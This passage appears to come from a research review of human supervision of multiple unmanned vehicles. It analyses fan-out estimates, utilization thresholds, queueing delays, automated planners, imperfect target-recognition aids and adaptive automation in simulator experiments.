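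The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then leveled off. Participants with six or eight robots collected only about three more objects than with two, although they also reached objects deeper in the maze. They lost significantly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object, so someone with expensive robots might stop at four.

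A follow-up, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), tested 64 people on several versions of the simulator. In the basic version, the number of objects again peaked at about six robots, while losses increased with team size. The overall score seemed to fall with eight robots, although participants could have avoided this by leaving the extra robots outside the maze, where they were safe. Some did, but on average people with eight robots sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute, they hurried to reroute robots that they should have called back earlier.

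The decline therefore came partly from operators misjudging how much they could handle. Software that held two robots back until the operator caught up might have prevented it without making anyone better at supervising robots.

### Why the capacity estimate followed the team size

The original capacity formula, FO = NT/IT + 1, uses only neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Crandall and Cummings found that interaction time hardly changed with team size, being only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Neglect time, however, was much longer in the larger teams, partly because their robots traveled farther into the maze and partly because people with few robots micromanaged them, rerouting robots that were already on their way, which cut periods of neglect short.

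The estimate of capacity rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the team. It fell within the observed range of four to six only when the researchers used data from teams of six or eight.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that an operator is never idle and attends to N robots in turn, spending the same time on each. Each robot works alone while the operator deals with the other N − 1, so

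NT = (N − 1) × IT

FO = (N − 1) × IT ÷ IT + 1 = N

For an operator who fills all the available time, the formula returns the number of robots the experimenter provided. The participants were not busy every second, and a robot's neglect time also ended when it reached its destination, so the actual estimates did not match the team size exactly, but they were still biased toward it.

Adding wait time to the formula, as Cummings and Mitchell had done, made the estimates fairly consistent. Robots in larger teams worked alone for longer but also waited longer for attention, and these changes partly canceled out. But the estimates were too low, so a designer who relied on them would have given operators fewer robots than they could manage.

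Crandall and Cummings also built a simulation from the behavior they recorded, including how people chose which robot to help next. It predicted results for similar team sizes reasonably well, but did worse when they used data from two robots to predict results for much larger teams. This is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid testing large fleets, because people behave differently with two robots than with eight.

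### Mixed vehicles and attention delays

The maze studies reported interaction and neglect times rather than utilization. The experiments with RESCHU, the MIT simulator mentioned earlier, connected utilization to delays. Operators guided a mixed team of vehicles and searched images for targets, which is closer to aerial target identification than finding cities on a map. (The later version that Mobility Engineering Technology describes has a different mission, in which the operator defends an oil platform at sea.)

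In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) tested a queueing simulation of one operator supervising a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, using data he collected from online participants. In the simulation, vehicles waited longer on average when the time they needed from the operator varied by more than 40%. Nehme also used the simulation to look for better designs, including some that could reduce average waits by 30%. He tested some of the resulting recommendations in further experiments, which confirmed the predicted benefit.

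Queueing theory explains why variation matters even if utilization stays the same. When jobs arrive at random and the operator takes them in order,

mean wait = s × U × (1 + c²) ÷ (2 × (1 − U))

Here U and s are utilization and average job time, as before, and c is the standard deviation of job times divided by their average. If utilization is 70% and every job takes 30 seconds, the mean wait is 35 seconds. If half the jobs take 10 seconds and half take 50, utilization and average job time stay the same, but the mean wait rises to 51 seconds. A utilization limit that works for identical drones may therefore be too high for a mixed team.

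This formula assumes that operators turn to the next job as soon as they finish the last one. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) studied the delays that occur when they don't. In an experiment with 74 participants, they measured how long vehicles waited because of inefficient attention, for example because the operator was slow to switch to them. These waits were longer when utilization was high. The researchers then added this relationship to a simulation, so that a busier operator took longer to attend to a vehicle. With this change, the simulation reproduced the experimental data more accurately and made better predictions for other combinations of vehicles.

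Even a short attention delay can have a large effect on a busy operator. If jobs arrive at random, average 30 seconds, and vary in length as in the earlier queueing table, they wait an average of 70 seconds when the operator is at 70% utilization. If the operator loses another five seconds before each job, the average job takes up 35 seconds, utilization rises to 82%, and the mean wait rises to about 156 seconds. Performance could therefore fall steeply around 70% utilization even if people's attention worsened only gradually.

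The results support the view that vehicles wait longer when operators are very busy, but they do not show that anything special happens at 70%. A gradual increase in waiting time, like the rise in errors that Lee and colleagues found, would fit the results as well as a sudden one. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Utilization depends on the person as well as the task, so someone who searches images slowly will be busier and will also tend to leave other vehicles waiting.

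Longer waits at high utilization also do not show that the curve is an inverted U, which would require performance to be worse at low utilization too. A related simulation used a parabola to add delays according to utilization. Without the parabola, the simulation overestimated performance with four, six and eight vehicles, as expected if it left out the effects of overload. But it underestimated performance with two vehicles. If having too little to do harmed performance, leaving out that effect should have led to an overestimate there as well.

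### How people improved an automated planner

In the next MIT simulator, OPS-USERS, software did more of the planning. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had each participant supervise two search drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to work together to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

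The vehicles divided the tasks by a kind of auction. Each one bid according to how much a task would improve its plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Vehicles with time to spare searched for new targets, but they planned only four waypoints ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with distance. They could therefore search their surroundings efficiently while neglecting a distant part of the map. An operator who noticed this could create a search task there, and the vehicles would bid for it.

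The operator also labeled each target as hostile, unknown or friendly, and approved every attack. The labeling was easy. When a vehicle found a target, the operator moved around a window until a symbol for the target's type came into view. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people identify targets in real imagery.

The software regularly prompted the operator to accept, change or reject a new plan. Participants completed three ten-minute sessions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, the researchers ran 27 trials in which one person immediately accepted every plan and never added a search task. Those trials measured how well the planner performed with almost no human judgment.

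Operators who guided the planner found up to 50% more targets, and the gain was more than 20% at every prompting interval. They also searched up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. With prompts every 120 seconds, they did not search significantly more ground but still found more targets, so they were probably better at choosing where and when to look.

The gain of up to 50% applies only to finding targets. Operators did not measurably improve how well targets were tracked or how many hostile ones were destroyed. Tracking required rapid calculation, and the planner already did it well, keeping track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Operators who changed the planner's plans destroyed no more hostile targets than the one operator who accepted them all. Once an operator had labeled a target as hostile, the software followed simple rules to get the armed drone into position.

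It also applies to only nine of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues analyzed those who consistently responded to the prompts as instructed, and these nine performed significantly better than the other 22. They changed about 30% of the plans rather than simply accepting them all, but the comparison is still between the planner alone and the people who worked best with it. A typical operator might have helped less. The gain would probably also be smaller with a planner that could look farther ahead.

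The nine participants searched less ground and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds. There was no significant difference between 45 and 120 seconds. The decline at 30 seconds is hard to interpret because it suggests overload, yet participants' utilization averaged only 44% and did not differ significantly between the three intervals (p = 0.080).

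The planner may explain part of the drop, because the vehicles also searched less ground with frequent prompts when the operator accepted everything. New tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan, so longer intervals left the vehicles more spare time to search. Operators may also have made worse decisions when reviewing plans every 30 seconds, but the search results cannot separate these two effects.

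Utilization changed surprisingly little. A ten-minute session had about 20 prompts at the shortest interval and only five at the longest. If each review took ten seconds, the prompts would account for 33% of the session at the shortest interval and 8% at the longest. That difference of 25 percentage points should have been obvious, since individual utilization varied by only about seven points around the average. Participants must have reviewed plans more quickly when prompts were frequent, or found other things to do when prompts were rare.

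Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that participants who followed prompts given every 120 seconds also reviewed plans between prompts. According to Hart, the researchers had designed the missions to produce a utilization of about 70%. The nine participants averaged only 44%, so the published comparison provides very little evidence about what happens near the threshold.

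### Four hours with little to do

Hart's own experiment used the same simulator to study low workload. If the Yerkes-Dodson law applies to workload, operators with too little to do should perform worse. Hart therefore made the vehicles ten times slower, extended the mission to four hours and included only four targets, one of which became detectable each hour. The planner prompted participants every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

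Hart tested 39 people and obtained usable data from 30. They worked three at a time in a mock control room, each on a separate mission. The possible distractions were snacks, magazines, the internet and the other participants. They received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. Hart videotaped them throughout.

Hart had expected the three groups to be busy 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. The tasks the mission required took only 2.41%, 1.69% and 1.58%. Yet total utilization averaged 11.4%, with no significant difference between groups. In a four-hour session, participants spent about four and a half minutes on required tasks and another 23 on work they chose to do, such as reviewing plans, creating searches and editing targets.

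Hart concludes that people gravitated toward a common level of utilization because they are uncomfortable with too little work. The experiment clearly shows that people added work, but not that they adjusted the amount to reach a particular level. The average required utilization differed by only 0.83 percentage points between the busiest and least busy groups, so total utilization would have differed by just as little if everyone had added the same amount of optional work. With about ten people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about four points or more.

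Besides being bored, participants may also have done the extra work because they wanted to win the gift card, and some of the work helped. Those with higher utilization found targets sooner. Hart scored target finding from 0 to 4, with lower scores better, and each extra percentage point of utilization went with an improvement of about 0.04. A person one standard deviation above average in utilization would be expected to score only about 0.3 points better than a person one standard deviation below. This small effect makes sense because operators had helped the planner in the ten-minute missions by creating search tasks.

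"Required" work was therefore only the minimum imposed by the software and the command center. An operator who did nothing else would have missed chances to find targets. However, participants with higher utilization kept track of a smaller share of the targets they had found, possibly because their extra searches took vehicles away from tracking. The value of optional work depended on whether finding or tracking targets mattered more.

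The experiment could not show whether performance follows an inverted U, because scores varied widely and everyone was at the low end of the workload range. Hart also found that people did better in some respects than in the ten-minute missions and worse in others. But the long mission had slower vehicles and fewer targets, so any difference could come from the length of the session or the pace of the task rather than from low workload.

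Attention may be a bigger problem than utilization in such missions. In the videos, participants focused entirely on the simulation 34% of the time and divided their attention between it and something else, such as eating or talking, 22% of the time. They paid no attention to it for the remaining 44%. Their focus declined over the four hours. Participants who were more focused tended to find and destroy targets faster, but the correlation was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

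Who does well may also depend on the pace of the work. The nine people who worked best with the planner in the ten-minute missions played more video games than average, but over four hours, regular gamers were worse than others at destroying hostile targets.

### Whether watching counts as work

Hart counted participants as busy when they had a planning, search, identification or weapons window open, and while they read or answered chat messages. Cummings and colleagues counted nearly the same activities. Neither counted time spent watching the map, yet a participant who opened a planning window and then looked at a phone might still be counted as busy.

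Hart's videos allow a comparison of different ways to count busy time in the same sessions. The minutes are calculated from the average percentages.

| What counts as busy | Share of session | Time in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Required tasks | 1.9% | 4.5 minutes |
| All recorded tasks | 11.4% | 27 minutes |
| All time focused on the simulation | 34% | 82 minutes |
| All time with at least some attention on it | 56% | 134 minutes |

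The average participant was busy for 2% to 56% of the session, depending on how "busy" was defined, so a 70% threshold can't be interpreted without a stated definition.

A measure of capacity should include only the watching that the mission needs, such as checking that a drone is still on its route. Some operators watch a quiet map because they have nothing better to do, and they can turn to a new task at once. Counting all watching would make them seem busier than they are.

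Suppose that each vehicle needs a three-second check every minute, which takes up 5% of the operator's time. With n vehicles, checking takes 5n% of the time, and the operator runs out of time when recorded work reaches

100% − 5n%

The limit on recorded work is 90% with two vehicles, 80% with four and 60% with eight. It is 70% only with six. If the experimenter counted the checks as work, the limit would be 100% in every case. (In practice, queueing would make performance suffer earlier.)

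This affects how many vehicles a designer would assign to one person. The next table compares how many vehicles an operator has time for, counting the checks, with how many a 70% utilization limit allows without counting them.

| Recorded work per vehicle | Vehicles the operator has time for | Vehicles allowed by the 70% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of operator's time | 10 | 14 |
| 10% | 6 | 7 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 |

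In this example, the 70% limit is slightly too low when each vehicle needs a lot of work and much too high when it needs little. Better automation usually reduces the number of commands an operator gives, but it may not reduce the need to watch as much. The threshold could therefore be least reliable for the highly automated fleets that designers most want to use it for. The Illinois pilots were an extreme case, because their searching hardly appeared in the recorded work.

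Separating necessary watching from idle watching is difficult. Between interactions, operators spend some time working out which vehicle needs help and some just monitoring progress. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme modeled this time in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a journal paper with the same title as the 2008 report. They did not separate the two activities because they would have had to know what the operator intended.

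They explain their method with an invented record of 18 time steps. The operator works on a vehicle during 11 of them, so utilization is 61%. That figure is correct if the operator spent the other seven steps waiting for something to happen. An operator who spent them all deciding what to do next was busy the whole time, but the record would look the same. Eye tracking, which other researchers have used to predict overload, can show where someone is looking, but a person may look at a vehicle while deciding how to help it or while waiting for it to arrive.

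Experimenters have more control over task load than over utilization. In Hart's study, they set how often the planner prompted people but left them free to do six times as much work as the mission required. Overloaded operators can skip tasks, and utilization cannot exceed 100%, however much work is waiting. A proper test of the 70% threshold would randomly assign people to task loads meant to put utilization above or below it, limit optional work and record skipped tasks. Repeating the test with missions that require different amounts of watching would show whether the threshold changes.

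## Target identification with imperfect or adaptive automation

Software that recognizes targets is most useful to an operator with many drones, who has little time to look at each image. That operator also has little time to notice the software's mistakes. If the software labels a share r of the targets correctly, and the operator corrects a share c of its errors without spoiling any correct labels, the final share of correct labels is

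r + (1 − r) × c

If the software is right 90% of the time and the operator corrects half of its errors, their combined accuracy rises to 95%.

Checking takes time, however. The drones in the first worked example each send an image every 120 seconds. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to classify an image unaided, 15 seconds to check a suggested label thoroughly, and 4 seconds to accept one without checking. A 70% limit on utilization then allows four drones without the software, five if the operator checks every label, and 21 if the operator accepts them all, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from not checking. But 21 drones send 630 images an hour, and about 63 of those would keep a wrong label.

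*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes Air Force experiments that include examples of both costs. In one, people supervising one or three drones took longer on routing when the software did more of the work, because they spent time checking its imperfect proposals. In another, people with highly automated routing missed a bad route that came after a run of good ones.

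### Missed targets and false alarms

Recognition software typically gives each object a score and marks those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed targets but more false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) reports that designers usually set it low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. Frequent false alarms can produce a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond slowly to alerts or ignore them.

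Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses in an experiment with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to counter the drift of a ball on the screen while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In 40 of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alerts caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

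Students whose alert gave false alarms did worst. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose alert missed failures and 3.03 for those with no aid. They accepted 35% of the false alarms, whereas students whose alert missed failures overlooked only 5% of those failures. However, the students with the misses became too ready to report a failure, reporting one in 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. These rates amount to about 15 wrong answers in 80 trials with the false alarms and about 9 with the misses.

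The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so it provided very little information. If students had ignored it, they should have done about as well as those with no aid, but evidently they could not ignore it. Both unreliable aids also seem to have drawn attention away from the joystick task, even before an alert sounded. The two aids did not differ significantly on that task.

Levinthal and Wickens compared the effects of false alarms and misses on people supervising two or four drones. Dixon and colleagues report that the results resembled those of an earlier single-drone experiment, in which false alarms during target search disrupted other tasks at least as much as misses did.

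A higher threshold is not always better. In the gauge experiment, each failure lasted at least 18 seconds, so operators had time to catch those the aid missed. In the Air Force videos, targets stayed in view for only two or three seconds on average. If the software misses one while the operator is looking at another drone, the operator loses the chance to see it. Misses may therefore do more harm with moving video, and false alarms may do more harm with still images that wait in a queue.

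### Following wrong advice

How the software presents its help also affects whether people catch its errors. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues that did not involve drones. Participants chose the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software listed possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the judgment to the participant. Other versions ranked the pairings, showed the best three or recommended one. The advice was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

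When the advice was correct, a single recommendation improved accuracy the most. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list. The drop was larger with the 80% software, probably because people who rarely see errors stop checking for them.

Better software may therefore reduce final errors by less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose people follow 40% of the wrong advice from software that is right 60% of the time, and 70% of the wrong advice from software that is right 80% of the time. They would act on wrong advice in 16% of cases with the first program and 14% with the second, although the second makes half as many errors.

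Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested software that mislabeled some targets in a mission with four drones. Their 41 participants completed four five-minute missions, labeling soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral in order to choose a safe route for a convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed the targets they found, but missed 2 of the 26 in each mission. In the manual mode, participants labeled every photograph themselves. In the other modes, the software labeled the 24 targets it had found, two of them wrongly. Participants could read its suggestion before choosing a label (advice), confirm or change a label already filled in (consent), or change a label already in effect (veto). Unlike management by exception, the veto mode set no deadline for changing a label.

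| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The consent and veto modes were significantly better than the other two for accuracy and workload. But under veto, participants corrected the fewest wrong labels and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed.

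The software alone would have identified 22 of the 26 targets correctly, or 84.6%. If the scores count all 26, participants in the veto mode got about 23 right, making up for only one of the software's four errors. Participants in the advice mode did hardly any better than the software alone.

A small drop in the software's accuracy could therefore have erased the advantage of veto over manual labeling. With two more wrong labels in each mission, the software alone would have labeled 20 targets correctly. If participants had still made up for a quarter of its errors, they would have reached 21.5, slightly below their 21.9 in the manual mode. They might have checked more carefully after seeing more errors, but the experiment did not test this.

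Consent looks like the best of the four modes with four drones, as it did in the 2002 experiment with advice that was correct 95% of the time. It reduced workload almost as much as veto did, and participants corrected more errors. However, participants had to confirm each target, about 24 in five minutes. With eight drones they might have to confirm 48, and could start confirming labels without looking at the photographs.

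Rebensky and colleagues also removed six participants whose trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. They may have relied on the software unusually heavily or hardly at all, so operators in general probably vary more than these results suggest.

### Longer sessions

Five minutes gives people little time to lose concentration, but over longer periods, people who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) studied sustained attention in people who operated several simulated drones with automated support. According to Rebensky and colleagues, the software was right 86% of the time and waited for the operator's consent. They cite this experiment, among other work, as evidence that unreliable software lowers trust and performance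 and raises stress, while reliable software makes people more likely to accept its false alarms.

A long session could make the second risk worse. If the software labels one object every 30 seconds and is right 86% of the time, it makes an error about every three and a half minutes on average. If it is right 99% of the time, it makes one every 50 minutes on average. An operator waiting that long is in a similar position to Hart's participants, who often stopped paying attention during their four-hour mission. The more accurate software would still make far fewer errors, but the operator might catch a smaller share of them.

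### Aids that switch on when performance falls

Adaptive automation changes how much the software does during a mission. It can keep operators involved by helping them only when they need it, for example when their performance falls. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested an adaptive target-recognition aid in a simulated reconnaissance mission with one drone and one ground robot. Participants identified targets that the drone found, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes to its icons. People often miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere, so the researchers used change detection as a running measure of situation awareness.

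The experiment had three conditions. In the manual condition, participants identified every target themselves. In the static condition, the aid took over identification for everyone at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over only for participants who had detected fewer than 50% of the changes.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that participants detected changes about equally well in all three conditions before the aid came on. Afterwards, they detected significantly more changes with either kind of aid than without one, and the most with the adaptive aid. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units showed the same pattern. Workload was lower in both aided conditions than in the manual one.

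The advantage over the static aid is surprising, because the adaptive aid helped only some participants. If the benefit came entirely from having less to do, helping everyone should have worked at least as well. Perhaps people who were coping well stayed more involved when they kept identifying the targets themselves.

Ruff and Calhoun describe similar results with several drones. The software in those experiments used participants' performance on five tasks to adjust how much it helped them analyze images. Participants did better on image analysis and on other tasks than when the amount of help was fixed. But the software increased its help more often than it reduced it, because participants who already had a lot of help struggled to meet the standard for reducing it. When the researchers made that standard easier to meet, participants spent more time at lower levels of automation and still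 analyzed images faster and more accurately than with fixed help.

The researchers then tested whether the timing of the help mattered. Among 24 new participants, one group's level of help changed with performance, while the other's changed on a timetable. The two groups did not differ significantly. Any change may renew people's attention, whatever triggers it. But with about 12 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of at least 1.2 standard deviations. The performance-based group also had significantly more changes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

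The mere fact that something changed during the mission is a less convincing explanation for the reconnaissance results, because the static aid also switched on partway through and helped less than the adaptive one.

In another experiment, participants could choose how much the software helped them. They noticed slightly more changes on the display than when the software chose the level of help, but spent slightly longer on the images, presumably because managing the help was an extra task. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, which needed a response only to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted participants tended to choose a level that required their consent. Two operators with the same software could therefore check very different amounts of its work.

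These experiments show that adaptive help can free attention for other tasks, but they provide less evidence about errors in target recognition. In the reconnaissance mission, the aid identified targets for the participants, and the main measures concerned the map, the threat and workload. An aid that switches on when the operator is struggling takes over when the operator is least able to check it. Researchers could test how serious this problem is by planting wrong labels after the aid comes on and counting how many the operator corrects.

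Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that performance measures can also take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change. By then, a short period of overload may be over.

### Advice on what to do next

Other systems help operators decide which drone to attend to but leave them to identify the targets. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019) had 30 participants supervise six drones on reconnaissance and strike missions. When a drone entered a target area, the participant searched a photograph for a text box that represented the target, then clicked a button to report whether it was there. Each session lasted about ten minutes and included 170 of these tasks.

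Participants used both a conventional control station and an adaptive one. The adaptive station tracked their gaze and showed which drone to deal with first, based partly on the time each drone had left and how long that participant usually took. It also displayed the time remaining and turned parts of the screen red when a drone had five seconds or less left.

| Measure | Conventional | Adaptive |
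|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Jobs completed correctly | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Average time per job | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All four differences were significant, but two percentage points amount to only about three more jobs out of 170. Lim and colleagues calculated fan-out by dividing the time available for the jobs by the time participants needed, so if the available time stayed the same, finishing each job about 8% faster would automatically raise fan-out by about that much. The increase in fan-out is therefore not separate evidence of greater capacity. Participants also completed more than 95% of the jobs with six drones, so a fan-out of three clearly understates how many they could handle in this task.

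If the times include only the work itself, participants were busy for about 91% of a ten-minute session with the conventional station and 83% with the adaptive one, both above the 70% threshold. They still completed nearly all the jobs. The jobs were simple and lasted only a few seconds, so this result may not apply to harder images.

It is unclear how much the gaze tracking contributed, because participants rated the color change on the drone panels as the most helpful feature and rated the priority display much lower. A countdown that turned red might have worked nearly as well without gaze tracking. The description of the procedure also puts the conventional station first, although the results section describes the order as random. If everyone did use the conventional station first, practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

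Operators' pupils were about 3% smaller with the adaptive station, which Lim and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower workload. But pupils also respond to light, and the two stations' screens had different colors.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of advice in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with six drones. A neural network examined the drones' images for people. When its confidence was high, the drone stopped and waited for the operator to approve or reject the sighting. When its confidence was lower, the drone searched the spot further. Operators could change the two confidence thresholds and the drones' height and speed.

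The advising software suggested up to three actions at a time, such as handling a particular alert, attending to a stuck drone or changing the thresholds. It ranked the actions with a model trained on about 1,000 synthetic missions, which the researchers had generated from a small number of recordings of human operators. Participants completed two 20-minute missions with the advice and two without it.

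With the advice, they found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area. The area result is fairly strong (p = 0.002), but the target result is tentative because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.08 in a two-sided one. Workload did not differ significantly (57.5 with the advice and 58.9 without it).

The advice may have helped partly by reducing interruptions. Participants changed the search settings 6.75 times on average with the advice and 2.25 times without it. When the researchers tested the software on recorded missions, it sometimes suggested raising the confidence thresholds but never lowering them. A false alarm in this mission used up flight time as well as the operator's attention, because the drone stopped to wait for an answer. Higher thresholds would have kept the drones moving but risked missing more people.

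Participants followed most of the advice, but Barr and colleagues did not test how they would respond to bad advice. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the software and 6.8 without it, though nobody flew more than six.

### Capacity when the aid is wrong

The experiments with drones differ in what the software did and in how much they reveal about its errors.

| Experiment | Vehicles | Reliability of the aid | Detection of its errors | Workload with the aid |
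|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebensky and colleagues | 4 drones | About 92% for finding targets and for labeling them | Lowest when labels took effect without approval | Lower with consent and veto, about the same with advice |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 1 drone and 1 ground robot | Not given in the 2007 summary | Not given in the 2007 summary | Lower |
| Lim and colleagues | 6 drones | Not tested | Not tested | Probably lower, judging by pupil size |
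| Barr and colleagues | 6 drones | Not tested for the advice | Not tested for the advice | No significant difference |

All four kept the number of vehicles fixed, so, like the strike experiment, they cannot show how many more vehicles people could have managed.

The improvements that Lim and Barr measured may hold up fairly well even when the software makes mistakes. If it sends the operator to the wrong drone first, the operator loses a few seconds and may miss a deadline, but still judges each image. A wrong label can enter the record or lead to an attack unless someone notices it. Software that helps operators find the next task is therefore more likely to increase their capacity than software whose labels they have no time to check.

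Accurate software can easily hide this difference in an experiment. Suppose an operator with four drones corrects 80% of the software's errors, and an operator with twelve corrects only 20%. If the software is right 95% of the time, final accuracy is 99% with four drones and 96% with twelve. In a mission with 26 targets, that is a difference of less than one target, which a small experiment would probably miss. If camouflage or bad weather lowers the software's accuracy to 70%, final accuracy is 94% with four drones but only 76% with twelve.

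## Studies that separate vehicle count from workload

Adding drones to a mission usually adds work too, because each drone brings its own images, targets and alerts. The Air Force munitions test, for instance, used four targets with four munitions and 16 targets with 16 munitions. If performance falls with eight drones, the operator may be limited by the number of images per minute rather than the number of aircraft. This distinction matters to designers, who hoped for anywhere from four drones per operator to hundreds, as Hancock and colleagues noted.

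To separate the effects of vehicle count and workload, an experiment has to vary them independently. Suppose operators classify 95% of images correctly with four drones and three images per minute, and 70% with eight drones and six images per minute. The table shows three explanations of these invented results and what each predicts for the other two combinations, four drones with six images per minute and eight drones with three.

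| Drones | Images per minute, all drones together | If only images matter | If only drones matter | If only the combination is too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 6 | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 3 | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 6 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The middle rows distinguish the three explanations, but many experiments test only the first and last rows, where all three predict the same result. To keep the total at three images per minute, each of eight drones must send images half as often as each of four drones. A few earlier experiments came close to this design. The Tomahawk experiment combined three missile counts with two tempos, and Galster, Knott and Brown varied target density as well as the number of drones.

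### Two to four vehicles, four or eight targets

Huang, Alqatami and Zhang (2024) varied the number of vehicles and the number of targets separately in *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance*. Sixteen students at Tsinghua University searched a simulated six-room house for four or eight colored cubes, using one or two air vehicles and one or two ground vehicles. Participants clicked on a position to send a vehicle there, waited for it to arrive and looked at the picture it sent back. They then marked each cube's color and letter on a paper map. Everyone completed all eight combinations of vehicles and targets.

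The table omits the three-vehicle combinations, whose times and mental demand fell in between. Mental demand comes from the NASA-TLX. The last row shows how much participants used their vehicles, not how busy they were themselves.

| Measure | 4 targets, 2 vehicles | 4 targets, 4 vehicles | 8 targets, 2 vehicles | 8 targets, 4 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 100% | 95% | 93% |
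| Completion time | 87 s | 100 s | 175 s | 210 s |
| Mental demand | 47.2 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 75.5 |
| Vehicle utilization | 83% | 62% | 76% | 54% |

Participants took 15% to 20% longer to search with four vehicles than with two, even though four could visit more rooms at once. Huang and colleagues present this as a drawback of adding vehicles, but the differences in time were not significant (p = 0.33 with four targets and 0.18 with eight). It is safer to conclude that the extra vehicles did not noticeably help. Huang and colleagues attribute the longer times to the effort of switching between aerial and ground views, but they did not measure that effort.

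Doubling the number of vehicles raised mental demand by 13 points when there were eight targets, a significant increase, and by 5 points when there were four, which was not significant. This suggests that extra vehicles are more of a burden when there are more targets to find. However, Huang and colleagues analyzed the two target levels separately and did not test whether the effect of vehicles differed between them.

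The experiment varied the total amount of work but not the amount per minute. Participants had no deadlines, and with two vehicles they spent about 22 seconds per target whether there were four targets or eight. Anyone who found four vehicles too many could also leave some parked, and the drop in vehicle utilization suggests that people did. A drone neglected in flight, however, might run into trouble.

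### Swarms that change size

The students had the same number of vehicles throughout each search, but real fleets lose drones to breakdowns and gain reinforcements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect someone watching a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate their own movements.

Two online studies had 16 and 18 participants from Britain and the United States. In each seven-second clip, drones in four colors flocked across a map, and one of them disappeared after two to four seconds. Participants reported the color of the missing drone and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Guessing would give the right color about a quarter of the time. The size of the swarm varied, but every clip required one answer.

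The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm stayed the same size or changed by two drones. The second study used swarms of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 drones, and the swarm could stay the same size or change to any of the others. Each possible pair of consecutive sizes occurred four times in the first study and three times in the second, which makes 100 and 75 clips, not counting a warm-up. In the first study, for example, the researchers could compare responses to 12 drones after a clip with 10, 12 or 14.

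The next table compares clips after a change with clips in which the swarm was the same size but had not changed.

| Size of change | Accuracy | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drones | Little difference | Same or lower after an increase, same or higher after a decrease |
| 4 drones | No clear pattern | Similar to a change of 2, but less consistent after a decrease |
| 8 drones | Lower after an increase, higher after a decrease | No clear difference |
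| 12 drones | Similar to a change of 8 | No difference |

Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases help people adjust to a larger swarm, but that some of the earlier workload remains after small decreases. They think large changes shock people into a mental reset, which removes both effects. They suggest that designers consider adding drones in small steps and removing them in large ones.

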